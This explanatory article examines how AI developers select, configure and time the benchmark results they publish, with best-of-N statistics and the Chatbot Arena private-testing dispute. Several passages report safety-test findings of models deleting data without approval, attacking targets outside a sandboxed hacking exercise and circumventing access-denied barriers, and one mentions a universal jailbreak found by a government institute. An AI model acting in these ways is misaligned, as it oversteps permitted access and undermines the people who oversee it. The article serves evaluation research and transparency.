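# Selective publication of AI benchmark results and the case for continuous, independent evaluation

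## What is a frontier model tested on, and who publishes the results?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains it, decides when to release it and tests it many times before then. Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A test is an internal evaluation if the developer runs it and a third-party evaluation if any other organisation does, whoever pays for it.

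Most readers see the results in two documents. The release post announces a model and usually includes a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rival models. The system card, which some developers call a model card, is longer and reports tests of safety as well as capability. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

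### From checkpoint to public use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its history so far shows who tests a model at each stage and who controls the results.

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints and required alignment tests (tests of whether a model keeps to what people intend) before its own staff could use the model. OpenAI then restricted use for a period before making Astra more widely available inside the company. At this stage the developer runs the tests, holds the results and decides whether to share them outside the company.

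The same is true of the larger round of internal tests before release. Some of these tests depend on material that no outsider has. In one, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and simulated how Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have continued each one. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. An outside group could check the reasoning behind such a test but could not repeat it without OpenAI's records.

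Outside testers usually get access to a model late in its development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests knowledge of biology, had four business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The testers and the developer both see these results. OpenAI included the institute's findings in its system card, even unflattering ones, and some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. However, evaluators told NPR that there is no standard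 for what such reports include or leave out.

The developer chooses which results to publish on release day. The score table in OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has forty rows, eight of which are labelled "internal", meaning that OpenAI both built and ran the test. Publishing results and releasing a model are separate decisions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it had decided not to make that model generally available.

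After release, anyone with access can test the model and publish the scores without asking the developer. Meanwhile, the developer keeps revising both the documents and the product. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised Astra's system card on three dates, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. Anthropic corrected the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, two days after publishing it. One error concerned the setting at which the model had done best.

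Outside evaluators fall into a few groups. Public benchmark trackers such as Epoch AI run some benchmarks under consistent settings and collect other scores from leaderboards and primary sources. Nonprofit evaluators such as SecureBio and METR specialise in particular risks and often get access to models before the public does. Government institutes, including the British one and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, test models in partnership with developers and write guidance for other testers. Academics often study how models are measured. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, comes from researchers who have studied the reliability of AI agents.

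### What a score is made of

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, contains 150 programming tasks. In one task, the model must fix a bug in how aiohttp, an open-source networking library, handles websockets (connections that stay open between two computers). The model receives a copy of the library's code and a description of the problem. It works alone and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen, and a patch that fails them fails the task. Further checks assess the quality of the code. The model's score combines its results on all the tasks.

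A benchmark's scoring rule affects the result in ways that a reader of the results table would not guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. At higher effort it solved more tasks correctly but also made small, unrequested edits to other files, and FrontierCode counts any such edit as a failure.

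Other benchmarks are much simpler. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access averaged only 34% on the larger set from which these questions were drawn.

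A benchmark score means little if the test questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Anthropic could not rule out contamination in its model's score on ArXivMath, a set of research mathematics problems, because the problems came from papers posted in June 2026 and the model's training data ran up to the same month. Testers guard against contamination by keeping questions private. NIST now tests volunteered models on data that it withholds from developers (*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*, 2026). A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. Anthropic therefore blocks websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and marks an answer wrong if the model found it on such a site.

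Even with clean questions, a model's score depends on how it is tested. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. The harness, which some testers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools and runs it through the test. Either can change a score by more than the difference between two rival models.

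Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores in two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. ARC Prize treats the first harness as a way to compare models under one minimal interface, and the second as a test of how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's release post lists 99.9% in the table and mentions the harness in a footnote.

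The effect is usually smaller. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness can shift scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Even the test computer's memory limit can affect results. Anthropic found that a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and then repeated one benchmark under six resource settings.

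A benchmark result should also include the number of attempts. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra scored 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four. To see how the rule for combining attempts changes a score, suppose a model answers a set of five multiple-choice questions, each with four options, five times.

| Question | Correct attempts out of 5 | Average over attempts | Majority vote | At least one correct |
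|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **64%** | **80%** | **100%** |

The average score, 64%, estimates how often a user who asks once will get a correct answer. Under majority voting, where the tester submits only the most frequent answer to each question, the same 25 answers score 80%. They score 100% if one correct attempt per question is enough.

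Voting across several attempts helps on questions the model usually gets right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.6, the correct answer wins an outright majority of five votes with probability 0.68. If each succeeds with probability 0.4, the chance of a correct majority is 0.32, so voting can lower the score on questions the model usually gets wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that these methods measure different things and advises testers to document which one they used.

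### Models, safeguards and deployed systems

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. A safety test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, the model encounters a barrier, such as an access-denied error, while doing simulated office work. Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. A safeguard test measures whether the developer's protections will hold against someone trying to defeat them.

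Each kind of test needs its own set-up. OpenAI switched off Astra's production safeguards to measure its hacking ability, because refusals would have hidden it. A score obtained this way does not measure what a member of the public could get out of the product. A safeguard test covers only the protections in place when it is run. The British institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the protections, in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

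People use a deployed system, which includes the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters, tools, serving software and any routing of requests between models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable, the version for the general public, has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the gap is probably real. OpenAI cautions in its release post that it tested its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, where the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

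### Three complaints about published scores

Critics of published benchmark results may be making any of three complaints, and the evidence for one does little to support the others.

A published score can be false, meaning that a correct run of the stated test would not produce it. This seems to be rare. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, one per developer, with its own runs and found no significant differences. GPT-5's published score was 85.7%, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Epoch noted that a developer could inflate this score by majority voting, but saw no sign that any had. The check covers only one benchmark, with standard errors of two to three points, so it would not have detected a small exaggeration. Honest mistakes also occur, and they don't always favor the developer. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical usefulness, is 63.4%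 in the release post and 64.7% in the corrected system card.

A developer can also mislead by choosing which accurate scores to publish. In July 2024 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, judged that specific claims about benchmark results were almost always correct but often selected in misleading ways. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, then compared the result with scores that other models had achieved without such prompting. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for its Claude 3 models, so Chan could not tell how GPT-4o had done on the other four. Developers sometimes disclose their selection, as when OpenAI states that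 Astra's scores are the "maximum at any effort". Repeating a published test will confirm the score without exposing the selection, so a critic also needs to know what else the developer ran.

The remaining complaint is that an accurate score has gone out of date. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with figures that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. By then OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, and Chan found that it beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. A developer can also change the system behind an unchanged name, so only a new test can show whether a model's own published scores still hold. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that launch scores reflect the version it evaluated at the time.

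## Which results do developers publish, and when?

Developers once compared their models in peer-reviewed papers, but now do so mainly in press releases and company blog posts. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark in the announcements that 11 developers published in 2025. The developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 model releases and 231 benchmarks. Developers highlighted benchmarks in 112 of the releases and none in the other 27.

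Developers rarely chose the same benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, is taken from that year's AIME mathematics competition and appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers picked benchmarks independently, two releases chosen at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time.

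Some of this scatter is harmless. The dataset covers models that produce text, code, images, audio and video, and a video benchmark can't test a coding model. More than a quarter of the benchmarks (28.1%) came out in 2025, so developers could not have used them for releases earlier that year. Still, whatever the reason, a reader comparing two models by their announcements will find few tests in common.

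Benchmark authors increasingly work in industry. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of them had industry affiliations and 39.0% had academic ones. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, industry's share was 64.5%. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had helped create, and 19 of those benchmarks dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. A company can build a good test and may have better material than a university, such as the employee tasks that OpenAI replayed for GPT-6 Astra. But a developer that writes a test also chooses the tasks, and it can look at its own model's score before deciding whether to announce the test.

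Developers also disagree about what a given score means. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its creators describe as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases.

The study covers only one year, so it cannot show how developers' choices have changed. The researchers left out system cards because they were studying how companies advertise models to the public. This affects the finding that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety or bias, because developers usually report such tests in system cards. Most importantly, the researchers could not see which tests developers had run but not published. They think it unlikely that the highlighted benchmarks are everything a company runs, but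 their data cannot show how much is missing or whether the missing scores are worse. The figures therefore measure how inconsistent the published results are, but do not prove that developers concealed any.

### The choices behind a table of scores

Three announcements from autumn 2026 show these choices in more detail: OpenAI's of GPT-6 Astra, Google's of Gemini 4 Carbon (October 28) and Anthropic's of Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9).

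The developer first chooses the benchmarks. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers 14 of them. OpenAI's table for Astra has forty rows but includes only three of those 14 in the same version: AutomationBench, which tests business workflows; Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests scientific work done by typing commands; and Humanity's Last Exam. It includes older versions of two others, FrontierCode and the computer-use test OSWorld, which is unsurprising for posts two months apart.

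All three companies published some losses. OpenAI listed Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam beside 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and Astra trailed a rival in four other rows. Carbon came first in 15 of the 17 categories in Google's comparison, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). On Anthropic's page, Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench. A reader still can't tell how many other losses the companies left out.

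The choice of rivals can change the apparent winner. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, the Polish technology site Tabletowo summarised the results in *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, with a table that compared only OpenAI's two new models and Fable 5.2. Astra leads that table on AutomationBench with 52.4%, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2. But Gemini 4 Carbon, which the table leaves out, had already scored 53.9%, according to Anthropic's page.

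Blank cells have a similar effect. In 13 of the 40 rows in OpenAI's September table, no other company's model has a score. Google's only entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has scores in eight rows. For three of the 13, OpenAI explains that Claude Fable refuses most of the questions, but it doesn't explain why Gemini is missing too. On Anthropic's page, Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks. Anthropic may have had no way to run the missing tests. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google released Carbon to developers on November 10, the day after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2.

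Settings are harder to judge because two companies can publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. The table below compares Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.2 with those in Tabletowo's summary of OpenAI's launch.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2, from Anthropic | Fable 5.2, from Tabletowo | GPT-6.2 Astra, from Tabletowo |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.6% | 44.2% |
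| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| AutomationBench | 51.4% | 51.4% | 52.4% |

Fable 5.2 leads on FrontierCode by 4.9 points using Anthropic's score and by 1.4 points using the other, lower score. Anthropic ran the model at "xhigh" effort, which is below the maximum. The lower score may come from a run at maximum effort. That would be consistent with Fable 5.1, which scored best on FrontierCode at medium effort.

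The main claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also depends on settings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared Astra at "xhigh" effort with Fable at maximum effort, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

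The nine missing tasks could not have changed which model scored higher. Fable scored 72.8% on its 113 tasks. If every task counts equally, full marks on the other nine would raise its score to 74.8%, still below Astra's 78.3%. The cost comparison is less reliable, because a model usually costs more to run at its maximum setting. A fairer comparison would give Fable's score and cost at several settings.

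OpenAI disclosed other decisions about settings in the footnotes to its September post. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, it reports a score of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's score to a 300-turn limit and says that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With that score, Astra's result is a little over three times Sol's, rather than about seven times.

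In another footnote, OpenAI reports giving Astra extra instructions for the older version of FrontierCode, including instructions to avoid "unrelated cleanup" and unnecessary test files. These resemble what the benchmark rewards. OpenAI says it based them on the instructions Astra receives in its coding product and did not optimise them for the test. Astra still finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5.

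Readers can weigh settings like these only if the developer describes them correctly. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected a system card's account of BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test. The company had described a grading change that it had not yet applied in the runs that produced the published scores.

Developers also choose which version of a model to score. In 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned Llama 4 in a public ranking. In a milder case, Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 includes three scores in the Fable column, two for cybersecurity and one for protein design, that it labels as results from Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards that only approved organisations can use. Many Fable users who ask for such work will get an answer from an older, less capable model, so those scores do not reflect what they are paying for. Google, too, ran its three main cybersecurity tests of Carbon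 with the safeguards off, according to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026).

Counting refusals as failures lowers scores more in some subjects than in others. Vals AI, an independent tester, ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 and let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable refused. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. Fable's score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Its overall score on Vals AI's index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few questions outside GPQA Diamond triggered the safeguards.

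Finally, developers decide when to drop a benchmark. OpenAI's September table has no row for GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. In November, OpenAI announced gains on GDPval v2, an internal successor, and reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest among the models the company had tested. OpenAI did not say in the September post whether it had run GPT-6 Astra on the original GDPval.

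### Announcement first, documents and access later

Developers also choose when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, so early users could not read about its safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This shows a gap in the practice, because developers themselves decide which models need a card.

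OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 both refer readers to a system card. Google published less when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Playtech noted that Google had not yet released full technical documentation, so outside developers could not confirm basic specifications such as how much text the model could take in at once. Developers also differ widely in what their system cards contain, which matters as much as when they publish them.

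Google also published Carbon's scores before most developers could use the model. When the comparison came out on October 28, only selected cybersecurity specialists had access, and Google gave no date for anyone else. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 among the rival models in the comparison. Developers in general got access to Carbon 13 days after the scores were published. By then Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, so part of the comparison was out of date before most people could check it. Google had released its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same way, with limited access on September 30 and wider access on October 13.

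Developers have good reason to restrict access at first, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a small group of early users gives the developer time to adjust its safeguards. This justifies delaying the model's wider release, but Google could also have held back the table until more people could test the model. However, an early announcement tells defenders and customers what is coming.

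Some independent test results were available during those 13 days. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Carbon at 59 on its Intelligence Index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Google reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. However, Playtech reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on an outside test of factual knowledge, meaning that it more often gave false answers. Both results could be right, since the two tests may measure different things, but Google's announcement included only the favourable one.

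### Good reasons to leave a result out

In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared Indian models with leading foreign ones using only public results. When a score was missing, the developer might not have run the test, might have run it without disclosing the score, might have excluded it for strategic reasons, or might have considered it irrelevant. Agarwal and Jain recorded all four cases as "not reported" because they could not tell them apart from the public record. An outsider can often check whether a reason for omitting a score is true of the benchmark, but it is much harder to establish whether it was the developer's actual reason.

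Of the reasons a developer might leave out a benchmark, saturation is the easiest to check. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Agarwal and Jain found no published scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for any of the four leading models in their sample. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, but 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. High scores on the older tests therefore don't show that a model is close to the frontier, and readers lost little when developers stopped reporting those tests.

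The same seems to be happening to GPQA Diamond. In OpenAI's September table, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the best and worst are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 leaves the benchmark out. But developers don't apply the rule consistently. OpenAI still lists ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, on which five models score between 97.5% and 98.5%.

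Outsiders can also check whether a benchmark is broken if its tasks are public. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, faulty test environments and bad grading. In 25.7% of tasks, the agent found a problem serious enough to make the task unsolvable. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

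The agent makes mistakes, so these rates are rough. Wang and colleagues compared its findings on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, with 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. The agent had found 14 of them, and 58% of its findings matched the maintainers' list. That share understates its accuracy because the list was incomplete. The flaws also affect results, since removing the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised models' average performance by 9.9% and changed their ranking.

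OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified in its internal evaluations and had named two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. The agent flagged both without access to OpenAI's explanation, which is good evidence that the company's stated reason was sound. Yet developers keep using other benchmarks with known flaws. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions that Baack and colleagues recorded for this benchmark came after that report. OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing scores on it in autumn 2026.

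Cost is a weaker excuse for a large company. One full run of Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam costs about $2,174, according to The Decoder. Fable 5.2's 113 tasks on Agents' Last Exam would cost about $6,800 at the $60.05 per task listed in Tabletowo's summary. These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, even if it repeats each test several times. They are harder to afford for a university group that wants to test ten models at four settings each.

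Of the reasons for withholding a result, security is the hardest to check. OpenAI's test of recent browser vulnerabilities contains 20 serious flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Publishing Astra's working attacks before users had installed the fixes would have helped criminals. OpenAI withheld the attacks but published the score. Security is therefore a better reason to withhold a model's methods than its score. If a developer says that even the score is too sensitive to publish, only someone with access to the test can judge whether that is true.

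## How much can selection inflate a score?

Every measured score is partly luck. If a developer tests several versions of a model and reports only the highest score, a practice called best-of-N selection, that score will tend to be inflated by luck. The size of the inflation depends on how many versions the developer tested and how noisy the test is. A developer can mislead readers just as much by leaving out whole benchmarks.

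### The best of several equal tries

Suppose a developer has N equally good versions of a model. Each version's measured score is the same true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ equal to the standard error of the test. The average of the N scores is a fair estimate of the true score, but the highest score overestimates it on average when N is greater than 1.

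With two versions, the average gain can be worked out by hand. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average gap is therefore 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, and half of that is 0.56σ. So a developer that tests the same model twice and reports the better score gains a little over half a standard error on average.

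For larger N, we can calculate the expected maximum from the fact that the highest score falls below a given level only if all N scores do. If Φ(x) is the probability that one standard normal error falls below x, the probability that all N do is Φ(x)^N. The expected maximum, in standard errors, is then the integral of x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) over all x, where φ(x) is the standard normal density. The table gives its value for several N. The last column shows how often the best of N equally good versions would appear significantly better than its true score, in a one-sided test that should be wrong only 5% of the time.

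| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points | Chance of a false "significant" gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 40% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 75% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 92% |

The first ten tries add about 15 points and the next 17 add fewer than five, so even a modest amount of private testing produces most of the inflation. Quadrupling the number of questions or votes halves the standard error, which also halves the inflation.

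Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the highest score tends to pick a better model as well as a luckier one. If true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is also 10, the scores will have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, and the best of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average version. About half of that lead comes from higher quality, and a fresh test would remove the rest, which is luck.

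Selection inflates a score less on a fixed benchmark, because all the versions answer the same questions. Questions that happen to suit one version will probably suit the others too, and a developer gains nothing from luck that all the versions share. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 27 versions adds an expected 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.0.

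Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand. In their scenarios, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The range is wide because the correlation between versions is hard to estimate, even with full data. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 questions from MMLU and 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. When all the questions were pooled, the typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90. Giving each benchmark equal weight made the combined score depend more on chance in GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, which supplied about 91% of the variance, and the correlation was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as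 the units that vary by chance.

An outsider who knew that a developer had tested 27 versions would still not know how much to subtract from its score. Often this makes little difference, because the published lead was already too small to mean anything. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and 391 failed an ordinary significance test before any allowance for selection. Of the three that passed, the top model's lead could withstand 17 hidden versions with a correlation of at least 0.56, but not 27.

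### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of best-of-N selection comes from Chatbot Arena, now known simply as Arena, which ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena converts these votes, or "battles", into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings, R:

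P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. Against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles and 243 models. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased models under code names and publishing only the result they preferred. To identify the owners, they asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. These counts are approximate because a model can misreport who made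 it.

The Bradley-Terry calculation assumes that the votes are a representative sample of a model's contests. Selection breaks this assumption. Arena rates the published version from its own votes, which contain no record of the 26 other versions that did worse.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy themselves. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

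Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because best-of-N selection exploits noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. Two identical copies would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. A company that could discard the lower score would still gain from the gap every time.

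The size of the gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that varied in quality and reported gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. These figures are inconsistent, since more tries can't produce a smaller gain. If 20 versions add 50 points, 10 should add about 41. Their detailed account of the simulation supports the lower figure, and the abstract published by the NeurIPS conference gives neither. Arena objected that both figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. This is a fair criticism of any single number from the simulation.

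The two sides give similar estimates of how much luck alone can inflate a score. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation behind the table above gives 14, and Singh and colleagues' approximation, which overestimates the gain for this few tests, gives 18. Arena added that the effect fades as new users vote. If Arena pools old and new votes, 3,000 new votes would halve the inflation. But a company announces its rank on release day, when the inflation is greatest.

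The larger disagreement is about real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues count the whole advantage of choosing the best version as bias and point out that it never disappears, however many people vote. Arena considers any lasting gain a real improvement and says that helping companies find their best model is part of its purpose. Arena's argument is stronger if the company releases the version it tested. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the top-scoring of 27 versions after 3,000 votes each will score about 42 points above average, and only four of those points are luck. Even then, the rating measures what Arena's voters like, and a developer that can afford to train and enter 27 versions has more chances to please them than one that enters a single model.

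Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any provider could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic groups and suspected that only some providers knew about the option. Both accounts may be accurate, because a policy open to everyone still favours companies with many versions to test.

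Private testing also gives developers data they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts chosen to resemble Arena's, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. Their MMLU scores didn't improve, so the gain was specific to this kind of prompt. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on Arena itself. But it suggests how a developer could raise its rating without making its model more capable in general.

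Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena stop companies from withdrawing scores and cap the number of private versions. As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a provider test several versions of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them, with no limit on the number of versions beyond the capacity of Arena's system. However, if a company releases a model that it had tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The fresh votes correct for scores that were high by luck, though the policy doesn't set a minimum number. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or suppress the score.

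### A different model on the leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its Arena entry ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The entry was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Meta had disclosed this in fine print, according to a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that had appealed to voters.

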